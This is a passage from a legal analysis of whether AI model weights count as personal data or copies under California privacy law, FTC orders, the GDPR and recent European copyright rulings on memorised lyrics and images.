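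Stout's brief came out 17 months after Newsom signed AB 1008, but its account of California law does not mention AB 1008. Stout writes that the law does not expressly treat weights as personal information, which is true because the legislature removed that wording. Stout also concludes that weights fall outside the law unless someone can reasonably link them to a person or the model discloses the information in an output. Under AB 1008, it is enough that a system can output the information, so a system might hold a Californian's private address before revealing it. A defender of the output-only view could answer that the clause covers whole systems and not weights, but Stout does not make that argument.

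### The rights that would reach a model

The California Privacy Protection Agency enforces the CCPA alongside the state's attorney general. Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, told the agency's board that the bill restated existing law. Businesses would still have to collect and keep no more personal information in an AI system than necessary. Consumers could ask to see, correct or delete it, and could stop the business from selling or sharing it.

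To answer an access request, a developer would have to work out what its model can output about the person. The right to stop sales could be more disruptive. Francis and colleagues note that if models contain personal information, buying or licensing one would carry the same obligations as buying or licensing a large database of it. One person's opt-out might then prevent a developer from licensing its model until it had dealt with that person's data.

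For deletion, they report that an analysis written for the Assembly's final vote suggested four methods:

- filtering what goes into and comes out of the system
- leaving the person's information out of the training data
- fine-tuning the model so that it no longer outputs the information
- changing the weights directly to the same end

Filtering does not change the weights, so its inclusion suggests that legislators cared mainly about outputs. If regulators decide that the model itself contains the information, a filter may not count as deletion. A filter also requires the company to keep, in some form, the information it is supposed to delete so that the software can recognise it. Fine-tuning and direct changes to the weights are forms of machine unlearning, which is still unreliable.

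Until the end of 2026, California's right to delete covers only information that a business collected from the consumer herself. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) announced a new law, SB 923, that extends the right to third-party information from 1 January 2027. An AI developer that holds a woman's chats and a data broker's profile of her currently has to delete only the chats, and will then have to delete both. SB 923 also lets businesses keep a list of people whose data must stay deleted, which a developer could use to keep her data out of its next model's training data.

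Much of what developers scrape from the web is not personal information under the CCPA. The statute excludes information that a business reasonably believes the consumer, or widely distributed media, lawfully made public, as well as truthful information on matters of public concern. The June 2024 draft of AB 1008 would have denied the first exclusion to information gathered by automated scraping. Industry groups argued that this would violate the First Amendment, and Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop the provision. A woman who posts her phone number on a public page therefore probably has no right under the CCPA to have a developer remove it from a model that memorized it. AB 1008 matters most for information that was never public, such as chats, purchase histories and data broker profiles.

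### The exemptions for health and financial data

The CCPA exempts most of the data that HIPAA and GLBA cover. Under the health exemption in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), the CCPA does not apply to PHI that a covered entity or business associate collects, or to patient data that meet a HIPAA de-identification standard. A for-profit clinic that trained Ronaghi's model on its own notes could therefore tell a Californian patient that AB 1008 gives her no rights over the model. Many hospitals also fall outside the CCPA because it covers only organisations that operate for their owners' profit.

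A clinic that avoids HIPAA by saying its weights are not PHI may find it hard to rely on the CCPA's exemption for PHI when a patient sends a CCPA request. It would have to argue that the weights contain no identifiable information, which a matched comparison could disprove.

De-identified data lose their exemption if someone re-identifies them. If an AI company buys de-identified notes from a hospital to train a model, and someone uses the model's outputs to identify a patient, the information about her would then come under the CCPA and any other privacy law that applies. The exemption does not specify whether its loss affects only the identified passage or the whole model.

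When a patient pastes her own hospital notes into a chatbot, HIPAA does not bind the chatbot's developer, so the CCPA's exemption for health information covered by HIPAA probably doesn't help the developer. If the developer is big enough for the CCPA to apply and has trained on her chat, she can ask it to delete what she typed, and she can argue under AB 1008 that the request also covers the model.

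The financial exemption covers personal information that a business collects, processes, sells or discloses "subject to" GLBA, according to a copy of the statute from Proteus Cyber, a software vendor. The mortgage company's 60,000 letters are therefore exempt, and so are weights that contain customers' details from those letters. But section 1798.150, which lets consumers sue over certain data breaches, still applies.

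That section allows damages of $100 to $750 per consumer, before inflation adjustments, if a business's poor security lets someone steal unencrypted information. It covers only certain combinations of data, such as a name with a Social Security number or medical information. Borrowers whose letters mention an illness might qualify. If a court counted only the 310 borrowers whose details the company could extract from the stolen model, and all of them qualified, the damages would be between $31,000 and $232,500. For all 20,000 borrowers, they would be between $2 million and $15 million.

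### California's enforcement so far

Neither of California's enforcers appears to have applied the AI clause to a model as of late 2026. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board decisions* lists 13 decisions from July 2025 to August 2026. Most were against data brokers, and the others were against Ford, the retailer Tractor Supply and a youth sports media company. In October 2026, the California Attorney General's Office announced a $1.8 million settlement with Lyft, which had allegedly failed to let customers opt out of data sales in its app (*Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview*).

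New rules on the clause do not seem close. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for November lists proposals on opt-out signals, privacy notices and easier ways to make requests, but no item on AI models. The agency has done more to regulate the supply of training data. Under its *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), brokers must disclose each year whether they shared data with developers of generative AI, and pay $200 for each day that their entry is wrong. A consumer can use the registry to find brokers that shared data with these developers and ask them to delete her record, but deleting it does not change a model already trained on it.

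### FTC orders to delete models

The FTC has acted against models without interpreting any definition of personal information. It enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and COPPA, which requires parental consent before online services collect personal information from children under 13. In several settlements, it has required companies to delete the data they misused and the models they built with it.

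| Company | What the FTC alleged | Legal ground | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo storage app (2021) | It misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Deception | Photos and videos from closed accounts, face data taken without consent, and models or algorithms developed with users' biometric information |
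| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its app Kurbo (2022) | It collected children's personal information without proper notice to parents or their consent | COPPA | The children's information, and models or algorithms developed with it |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain (2023) | Its face recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or accused some of them | Unfairness, and breach of an earlier FTC order | Customers' images, and any data, models or algorithms derived from them |

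Everalbum had combined faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it offered to business customers. The FTC's order gave the company 90 days to delete the resulting models. WW also paid a $1.5 million penalty. The Rite Aid case was mostly about how the company used the images, not how it got them. The order also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to tell outside companies that had received the images to delete them too.

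The FTC relied mainly on the companies' own statements that they had deleted the models. The orders required these statements in writing, under penalty of perjury, and a false one could bring heavy penalties. The FTC could later demand records, further reports and testimony, but the orders did not require an independent expert to search for leftover copies.

The FTC's deletion orders depend on how the company made the model. The Everalbum order covered any model developed wholly or partly with users' biometric information, whether or not its weights encoded any faces. The same wording would not cover a model that had memorized thousands of faces from lawfully obtained photos. The FTC therefore needs to find out only what the company trained on, which it can do from the company's files and employees, without extraction tests or matched comparisons.

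Stout writes that COPPA does not extend to statistical transformations of children's data once the data no longer identify anyone, and discusses the FTC's unfairness power without mentioning its deletion orders. The WW settlement complicates this reading of federal law, because it means a company can lose its model under a US privacy law even if the model has never disclosed anything. The settlement does not contradict Stout on whether weights are personal information, because the FTC never had to decide that question.

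### The cost of deleting a whole model

A deletion order can harm a company far more than the violation seems to warrant. A small fine-tuned model is quick to replace, but retraining a large general model can take months and be very expensive. Suppose a developer trains a model on a billion documents, including 1,000 chats it collected from children without their parents' consent. Under an order worded like Everalbum's, it would have to delete the entire model, just as if all the documents had come from children. Customers who had built products on the model would also lose it, although they had done nothing wrong.

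The main argument for ordering companies to delete models is that they should not profit from data they had no right to use. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, supported the Everalbum settlement for this reason and criticised earlier settlements that had let companies keep algorithms built from such data. The FTC's other penalties are also limited, because it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* made it harder to recover money for consumers. For a company whose main product is a model, the threat of losing it is probably a stronger deterrent than having to promise better conduct.

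No court has tested how far the remedy can go, because Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all settled. The Supreme Court's 1946 decision in *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* would probably matter in a contested case. The FTC had ordered a coat maker to stop using the misleading brand name "Alpacuna". The Court accepted that the agency has wide discretion over remedies, but sent the case back for the FTC to consider whether a less drastic remedy would be enough. An AI developer could argue that it should be allowed to keep the old model running while it retrains without the disputed data. That seems a fair compromise when the data were a small part of the training set and the model does not reveal them, but the argument is much weaker when the data were the main reason the model worked.

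Deletion is also incomplete when the developer has published the model's weights, because the FTC cannot recover every downloaded copy. An order may not make clear whether it covers a second model trained on the first one's outputs.

It is uncertain whether the FTC would still impose the remedy on an AI developer. In January 2025, shortly before its leadership changed, the agency finalised an order requiring the location-data company Gravy Analytics to delete past location data and products built from it. Since then, the FTC has become more cautious about restricting AI. In December 2025 it withdrew a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's plan to remove burdens on AI development. The Rytr order did not involve deleting a model, so its withdrawal is only indirect evidence. As of late 2026, the FTC does not appear to have ordered any company to delete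 a large language model.

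## GDPR: the dispute over whether a model is personal data

The FTC could make companies delete models without deciding what the models contained, but European authorities have had more reason to decide. The GDPR applies when a company collects personal data and trains a model on them, and again when a chatbot gives a user someone's personal data. In between, it applies to a file of weights on a server only if the file contains personal data. If the file does, storing, copying, selling or publishing it is "processing", for which the company needs one of the GDPR's six legal grounds.

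Data protection authorities disagree about whether a model is personal data. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national authorities agree on common positions, took a different view five months later. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) told the authorities to examine each model, because some may contain personal data.

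### Two ways to fall outside the law

Information is personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable living person. It can relate to someone through its content, its purpose or its effect, as the EDPB explains in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A medical file relates to the patient through its content. The value of a house describes a building, but it also relates to the owner when a tax office uses it to calculate the owner's taxes.

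A person is identifiable if the holder of the information, or anyone else, could identify her by means they are "reasonably likely" to use. The Hamburg Commissioner gives the example of a library card that shows only a number, which is personal data for anyone who can look the number up in the library's database. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about the IP addresses of visitors to German government websites, the EU's Court of Justice held that a means does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice. If no one could identify a person by means that count, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

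A developer can argue that its model's weights do not relate to anyone, or that nobody could reasonably use them to identify anyone. The Hamburg Commissioner makes both arguments.

### Hamburg's argument from tokens

The first argument is based on how models split text into tokens. A typical tokenizer divides the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") into "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. The same fragments appear in unrelated words, so "gel" can begin "gelogen" (lied) or "gelb" (yellow). The model has weights that, in some contexts, make "ller" more likely to follow "Mü" than "he" (as in "Mühe", effort), but it has no entry for Mia Müller. The Hamburg Commissioner considers these weights to reflect a pattern of the German language, not information about Mia Müller.

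The commissioner then compares tokens with things the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, including IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one, while tokens and the numbers that represent the relationships between them do not. On this view the weights fail the first half of the definition, so it does not matter how easily someone could identify a person from them.

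The commissioner draws three conclusions from this. Storing a model does not count as processing personal data. People can ask to see, correct or erase a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but they have no such rights over the model. Training must comply with the GDPR, but a violation during training does not make later use of the model unlawful. The Danish data protection authority had taken a similar position in October 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only aggregate findings.

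The argument is right about single tokens, since nobody learns anything about Mia Müller from the fact that "ller" often follows "Mü". But if a model completes "Mia Müller lives at" with her actual street and house number, its weights make that whole sequence likely, and the general patterns of German cannot explain why. A text file containing her address also consists of letters that appear in many other words, yet it still records where she lives. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, models learned invented people's birthplaces and email addresses, which existed only in a few inserted biographies. The Danish comparison with a statistical report fits a model that has memorized nothing about anyone, but not models like these.

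The commissioner also rejects a comparison with encryption, because a key restores all of an encrypted text and nothing restores all of a model's training data. That is true, but under the GDPR, recovering one address is enough.

### Extraction as an unreasonable means

The Hamburg Commissioner's second argument is that extraction attacks, even when they work, may not be means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The Commissioner points out that a model's output can match its training data by coincidence, and that attacks take expertise and time that ordinary users lack. To confirm a match, an attacker needs the training data, which developers rarely publish in full. Getting around a developer's safeguards might also be a crime under German law, in which case it would not count under *Breyer* as a means reasonably likely to be used.

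The possibility of coincidence is a good reason to require a matched comparison, but not to ignore the results of one. How much effort an attack takes depends on what the attacker wants. The commissioner discusses an attack on a commercial model whose 25 million queries cost $200, and objects that this figure leaves out the researchers' skill, their time and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. Someone who wants one woman's address doesn't need that text, because he can check the address on a map or by going there.

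Models also reproduce training text for people who are not attacking them. Barmina and colleagues occasionally saw this with ordinary sentences. Two of the four commercial models that Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested continued a book when simply asked to. The argument about illegality is stronger for a chatbot behind safeguards than for a published model, which anyone may download and prompt.

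The commissioner nevertheless tells companies that run models to install filters and other protections against extraction. The advice is sensible, but the protections would hardly be necessary if extraction were as unrealistic as the legal argument requires.

### Does the encoding matter?

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) reply in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that how information is encoded does not matter legally. A JPEG or MP3 file is personal data if software can turn it into something that identifies a person, even though nobody could recognize that person from the file's bytes. By the same reasoning, they argue, a model is personal data if people can extract personal data from it. Uploading such a model to a site like Hugging Face, or downloading it, would then be processing personal data, and an independent researcher who does so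 might be personally responsible under the GDPR.

A JPEG viewer shows the same picture every time, whereas a model may give an address on one run and not on the next, and it retains only part of its training data. The comparison with a JPEG therefore cannot show that a given model contains a given person's data, though it does rule out the claim that weights can never be personal data. Nolte and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the model and on how much effort retrieval takes. They think few models will qualify as anonymous, and they read the EDPB's opinion as implying that most models trained on personal data are personal data. The EDPB did not go that far.

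The scholars' demonstration is weak evidence about private people. They show that GPT-J completes "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". They chose a public fact so as not to expose anyone less known. The name is personal data, but it appears all over the web. The phone numbers that Nazare and colleagues recovered from the same model support the scholars' case better.

The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) took a middle position in the same month as Hamburg. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether someone is reasonably likely to enter the right prompt in a particular application. The mortgage company's mail-sorting model might then contain no personal data when used by mailroom staff, who see only categories, but contain some when used by an engineer who can prompt it freely.

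### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

The Irish Data Protection Commission asked the EDPB for its opinion in September 2024. Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and the national authorities had no common position on AI models.

The EDPB first sets aside models that developers build to provide personal data about people in the training set, such as a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice in order to imitate it. These are never anonymous. In other models, it says, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and the fact that only software can bring them out does not break their link to a person. Such a model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person whose data the developer used:

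- that someone could extract her data directly from the model, including by calculating probabilities
- that someone could obtain her data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

In both cases the likelihood must be "insignificant", given all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The first part of the test covers people who obtain the weights, and the second covers people who use a chatbot. An output filter can help a developer pass the second part but not the first. The EDPB also wants authorities to consider outsiders who gain access without permission, so a developer cannot ignore the risk of theft. California's clause on "systems" capable of outputting personal information leaves more room to argue that a filter is enough.

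The test applies to every person, so a low average rate of memorization does not satisfy it. Under the EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines, a dataset that is anonymous for only some people counts entirely as personal data unless the holder treats the parts separately. Nobody can yet divide a model's weights this way, so exposing even one person's data would probably bring the whole model under the GDPR.

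The opinion seems to go too far in one passage, which calls for authorities to check that no output relates to the people in the training data. Read literally, this would fail a clinic's model that guessed from a mention of metformin that a patient had diabetes, merely because her note was in the training set. The draft guidelines address this by comparing two versions of the data, one with the person's records and one without. A guess that works only when her records are included relies on them, but one that works equally well in both versions comes from knowledge about people in general and does not count against anonymity.

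This applies the matched comparison to one person at a time, but no developer will retrain a large model once for each person in its training set. If a developer can neither trace how an inference arises nor make the comparison, for example because it has deleted the original data, the EDPB would let it show instead that general knowledge could have produced the same answer. That seems workable for an inference linking diabetes and metformin, but it would not work for a ten-digit phone number.

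### What a developer has to show

A developer that calls its model anonymous has to prove that it is. The EDPB suggests that authorities look at which sources the developer chose, what personal data it removed or masked before training, and whether its training methods limit memorization, for example through differential privacy. They should also look at audits, tests against known attacks, and the ratio of training data to weights, since a model with many weights and little data has more room to memorize. None of these factors is decisive, and the depth of testing may differ between a model that anyone can download and one that only a company's employees can use.

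The GDPR's accountability duty requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance. If a developer's documents do not convince an authority that it took effective measures, the authority may find a breach of this duty, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model. Under the Hamburg commissioner's position, developers need no such proof because no language model contains personal data.

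The tests provide limited evidence. The EDPB concedes that withstanding known attacks shows only that a model withstands those attacks. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026), from the Swedish research institute RISE, goes further with the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand as memorized. Among 1,000 training records, it will flag about one by chance. If the model has memorized two or three of them, the extra flags will not stand out from chance, yet the law requires the risk to those people to be insignificant too.

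They recommend that developers first try a test on models in which they know what has leaked, as laboratories do with medical tests, and then report the smallest leak it can detect. One method is to plant made-up records in the training data, much as Wei and colleagues did with their biographies. The draft guidelines call for developers to document their testing but do not explain how to design a test or how good it has to be. They also do not mention differential privacy, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has said how strong its settings would need to be. A developer could therefore do everything on the EDPB's list and still not know whether its model is anonymous.

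### Models trained unlawfully

If a developer had no legal ground for training on someone's data, the EDPB says an authority can use its existing powers to fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. If erasing only that part is not possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both.

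Any such order must be proportionate. The authority may weigh the gravity of the infringement, the risk to the people concerned, the volume of data, the cost, and the option of retraining the model instead. A developer whose billion training documents included 1,000 unlawfully collected chats would therefore have a much better chance of keeping its model running while it trained a replacement without them than it would under an FTC order worded like Everalbum's.

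How the GDPR treats later uses of the model depends on whether the model still contains personal data and on who is using it. The EDPB describes three situations, and Hamburg's view leads to a different answer from the EDPB's in the first two.

| Situation | EDPB | Hamburg Commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| The developer uses its own unlawfully trained model, which still contains personal data | Authorities decide case by case; the unlawful training may make the later use unlawful too | The violation does not affect the later use |
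| Another company uses that model | The company should have checked how the developer made it | The violation is the developer's alone |
| The model is anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier violation should not matter | The same, for every language model |

In the second situation, the company should consider the source of the training data, for instance whether they came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has already found an infringement. The greater the risk to the people in the data, the more thorough the check should be. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but this declaration is not conclusive proof. National law may be stricter. Italy's data protection code, for example, bans the use of unlawfully processed data.

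In the third situation, a developer could keep some of the benefit of breaking the law by training on data it had no right to use, making the model anonymous, and then running it freely. The EDPB insists that the developer prove the model is anonymous. It also says that authorities may still act against the original training, citing the same powers, which include ordering the erasure of a model. It does not explain how an authority could order the erasure of an anonymous model if the earlier violation is not supposed to affect the model's use.

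### Personal for one holder and not for another

In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. Hamburg and its critics mostly argue as if a model is personal data for everyone or for no one.

The case arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so Deloitte could not identify the writers without further information, which it did not have. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed. A lower court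 annulled the EDPS's decision, and the EDPS appealed.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) summarises three findings. A person's opinions relate to that person, and the EDPS could establish this without examining the opinions' content, purpose and effect. Pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person", because pseudonymisation may effectively prevent the recipient from identifying anyone. But the SRB had to judge its duty to inform people from its own point of view at the time it collected their comments, so it should have told them about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify them.

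The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. It applied the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but described that regulation's definition of personal data as essentially identical to the GDPR's, according to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025).

The ruling is about written comments, not AI, so it does not decide the dispute over weights, but it does affect some of the arguments. If a model reproduces a comment that someone posted on a forum, it is hard to argue that the output does not relate to the person who wrote it. But Nolte and colleagues had argued six months earlier that data in a model are a kind of pseudonymised data and that pseudonymised data always remain personal. The second claim no longer holds.

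The EDPB had intervened in the case in support of the EDPS, and the European Commission in support of the SRB, according to the official notice of the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The EDPB has since made the holder's perspective the starting point of its draft guidelines, with several limits. A company that handles data on another's behalf must adopt the other's perspective, so a cloud provider cannot call a developer's weights anonymous just because it never prompts the model. A holder must also treat data as personal if it is likely to pass the data on to someone who can identify people from them. A ban in a contract is not equivalent to a ban in law and can only supplement technical protections. The EDPB also warns against relying on a holder's lack of motive, because motives are hard to prove and can change.

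### One address in a thousand answers

Suppose a developer trains a model on a web page that lists a woman's home address. When users ask for her address by giving her name, the model gives the right one in one answer out of a thousand and wrong ones in the rest. Comparable models that weren't trained on the page almost never give the right address.

A one-in-a-thousand chance per query may not count as insignificant, because the test is how likely someone is to succeed with reasonable means, and a simple program can query the model many times. A thousand queries give a 63% chance of seeing the address at least once, and 3,000 give a 95% chance. At the price in the attack the Hamburg Commissioner discusses, 3,000 queries would cost about two cents.

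The best argument for calling the risk insignificant is that the attacker would still have to recognise the right address among thousands of wrong ones. The strength of that argument depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. After 10,000 attempts, the right address will have come up about ten times, so it stands out if each wrong one appears only once or twice. If the model keeps returning to a few wrong addresses, the attacker needs some other clue, such as the part of town where she works. Wrong answers can also harm her or whoever lives at those addresses. The EDPB says that personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate, so a false address under her name can also be personal data.

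Unlike the attacker, the developer can calculate the probability of any address directly from the weights, without sampling, and can search its training data for the page. Under the EDPB's approach, the model is therefore personal data for the developer, which needs a legal basis to keep and run it, has to secure it, and may have to report its theft as a breach. The Hamburg data protection authority would apply the GDPR only to the model's answers.

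A travel agency might pay for access to the model through an API, a connection that lets its software send prompts and receive answers. The agency never holds the weights. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the draft guidelines do not specify whether to assess the weights or the answers in such a case. An answer containing the woman's address is personal data for the agency as soon as it arrives, whether or not the model itself is personal data. The agency will probably never receive such an answer, because it uses the model to summarise its own emails.

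If the model is what counts, the question is whether the agency could reasonably extract the address. It could run the 3,000 queries as cheaply as anyone, and the contract's ban on extraction and the agency's lack of interest in the woman would do little to make the model anonymous for the agency. A filter that blocked addresses and that the agency could not switch off would matter much more. The model might well then be anonymous for the agency and personal data for the developer, much as the comments might have been for Deloitte and the SRB. A limit on the number of queries is weaker protection, because a user can spread them over several accounts.

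The agency's position changes if it puts the model into a chatbot on its public website without a working filter. A former partner who knows the woman's name could then ask for her address as often as he likes. Under the draft guidelines, a person is identifiable for a holder that makes data available to others who can identify her, so the agency could no longer say that the model is anonymous from its point of view. It would also lose this argument if the developer delivered the weights, because the agency could then prompt the model without any filter. The developer cannot take the weights back if a better attack appears later, as Brännvall and colleagues note, whereas it can change or withdraw an API.

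The developer still has duties to the woman even though the agency cannot identify her. If *EDPS v SRB* applies by analogy, the developer should judge from its own viewpoint whether it must tell her who receives her data. The analogy is imperfect because the SRB collected the comments directly from the people who made them. For data from other sources, such as scraped pages, the GDPR has a separate duty to inform people, with an exception where informing everyone would take disproportionate effort.

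A model may memorize a person's address without anyone ever asking for it. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra et al., 2026) describes two views of such a case. On the first, memorizing the address is part of processing and needs a legal ground from the start. On the second, the model resembles a database that nobody has broken into, so the developer's duty is to keep the risk low. The paper argues that memorization always needs a legal justification, but that the harm grows as the information becomes accessible or leaves the setting in which the person shared it. This is close to the EDPB's position that the developer's duties depend on how likely disclosure is, not on whether it has happened.

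### What the authorities have done since

Discussion continued in Germany after the EDPB's opinion. The federal commissioner's *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025) invited comments until the end of August 2025. Berlin's authority, the Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2026), then helped lead the drafting of the EDPB's anonymisation guidelines. The guidelines are not final, and the public could comment on them until 30 October 2026 (Hunton, *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain*, 2026). The EU is separately considering changes to the GDPR.

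The same deadline applied to the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which make memorization relevant to whether training is lawful. Private companies that scrape the web usually rely on the legal ground of "legitimate interest". They must have a lawful interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. For that last requirement, the EDPB would let a developer count measures that limit memorization and the reproduction of training data. A developer that removes duplicates from its training data or trains with differential privacy would therefore have a stronger case that its training was lawful, even if it cannot prove that the finished model is anonymous.

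Such measures may matter even more for sensitive data. The GDPR generally prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception applies, and a developer that scrapes forums will inevitably collect some. The EDPB suggests that an earlier Court of Justice ruling on search engines, *GC and Others*, might excuse a developer that incidentally collects small amounts, if the developer takes measures to prevent collecting and spreading such data. If a model repeated a forum member's diagnosis when someone entered her name, that would be evidence that the measures had failed.

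Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has mostly worked through discussions with companies before they launch products. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes five years of this voluntary supervision, which is separate from its formal inquiries. It reports a significant increase in AI cases, partly because of generative AI. Its observations on AI technologies are grouped under transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions. There is no separate heading for whether a trained model is anonymous, the question the DPC put to the EDPB in 2024. A regulator that sees a product before launch can ask the developer to use less personal data or to explain itself better without deciding whether the model's weights are personal data.

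Findata, the Finnish authority that gives researchers access to health data, has to decide whether a model trained on patients' records may leave the secure computing environment where researchers trained it. According to Brännvall and colleagues, Findata asks the researchers to complete a questionnaire about how they built the model and what they will use it for, with one question among many about attack testing. That may well be enough for a simple statistical model with a handful of weights. For a language model fine-tuned on clinical notes, like the one Ronaghi and colleagues tested, a questionnaire without extraction tests could easily miss patients whose diagnoses the model reveals.

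## Copyright rulings on whether weights contain a copy

The Hamburg Commissioner's argument that weights record only how word fragments follow one another would apply to a song lyric as well as to a home address. Copyright owners control the reproduction of their works, so a model that contains a song may be an unlawful copy even if nobody asks it for the song. Courts have therefore had to consider this kind of argument in copyright cases. In November 2025, the High Court in London found that an image generator contained no copies of the claimant's photographs. A week later, the Munich Regional Court found that two OpenAI models did contain copies of German song lyrics.

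### Song lyrics in GPT-4 and GPT-4o

GEMA, Germany's music collecting society, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". It argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics and could reproduce them almost word for word, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*.

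The court had evidence that simple prompts could bring out essential parts of the lyrics, as Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025) explains. It also had evidence that the models gave the memorized tokens very high probabilities, "often close to 100%", according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. If every token in a 200-token lyric had a probability of 99%, random sampling would produce the whole lyric about 13% of the time, and greedy decoding would produce it every time. Popular lyrics are among the texts that models memorize most easily because they appear on many websites.

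The court held that memorizing the lyrics was itself a reproduction, separate from printing them in an answer. The law firm CMS reports that the judges thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. It was enough that the model could produce recognisable lyrics. The EU's copyright directive supports a broad reading, since it covers reproduction "by any means and in any form".

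OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows copying works to analyse them for patterns and trends. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied this exception to the copies made while assembling training data but not to memorization, because a lyric that remains in the finished model no longer serves any analysis.

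The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The case is under appeal. Conventus Law reports that the same judges have since applied their reasoning to the music generator Suno and six musical compositions. Not everyone accepts this reasoning, and Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* critically examines whether a "probabilistic, non-perceptible encoding" should count as reproduction.

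### Photographs in Stable Diffusion

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that, during the trial, Getty withdrew its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It kept its claim that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

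According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making its weights would have broken copyright law if Stability had done it in the UK. Getty did not argue that the model stores its photographs. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an infringing "article" can be intangible, so a model could in principle qualify. But she dismissed the claim because the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's works, as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

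According to the judgment, the weights do not directly store the pixels of the training images, and any one image changes them only slightly. The file size makes this plausible. Stability's former chief executive, Emad Mostaque, described squeezing 2 billion images into 2 to 4 gigabytes, or one or two bytes per image. The model therefore cannot have kept most of its training images, but it could have kept a few, and Lemley and Cooper point out that researchers have extracted some from Stable Diffusion. Since Getty did not claim that the model stored its photographs, the court had little reason to investigate whether it had memorized particular ones.

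In December 2025 Smith allowed Getty to appeal. Getty argues that an infringing copy need not be an actual copy, and it was due to argue this in the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If Getty wins, a model could be unlawful in the UK because of how its developer made it, whatever its weights contain. The FTC's deletion orders are similarly based on how a model was made. The appeal is therefore unlikely to tell data protection lawyers much about what weights store.

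The English and Munich judgments conflict less than their results suggest, because the models in the Munich case had produced the lyrics, while the claimant in the English case did not allege that the model's weights contained a copy.

### News articles and Gemini

*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar published his opinion on 3 November 2026. The opinion does not bind the Court, which has yet to rule (EconoTimes, *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights*, 2026).

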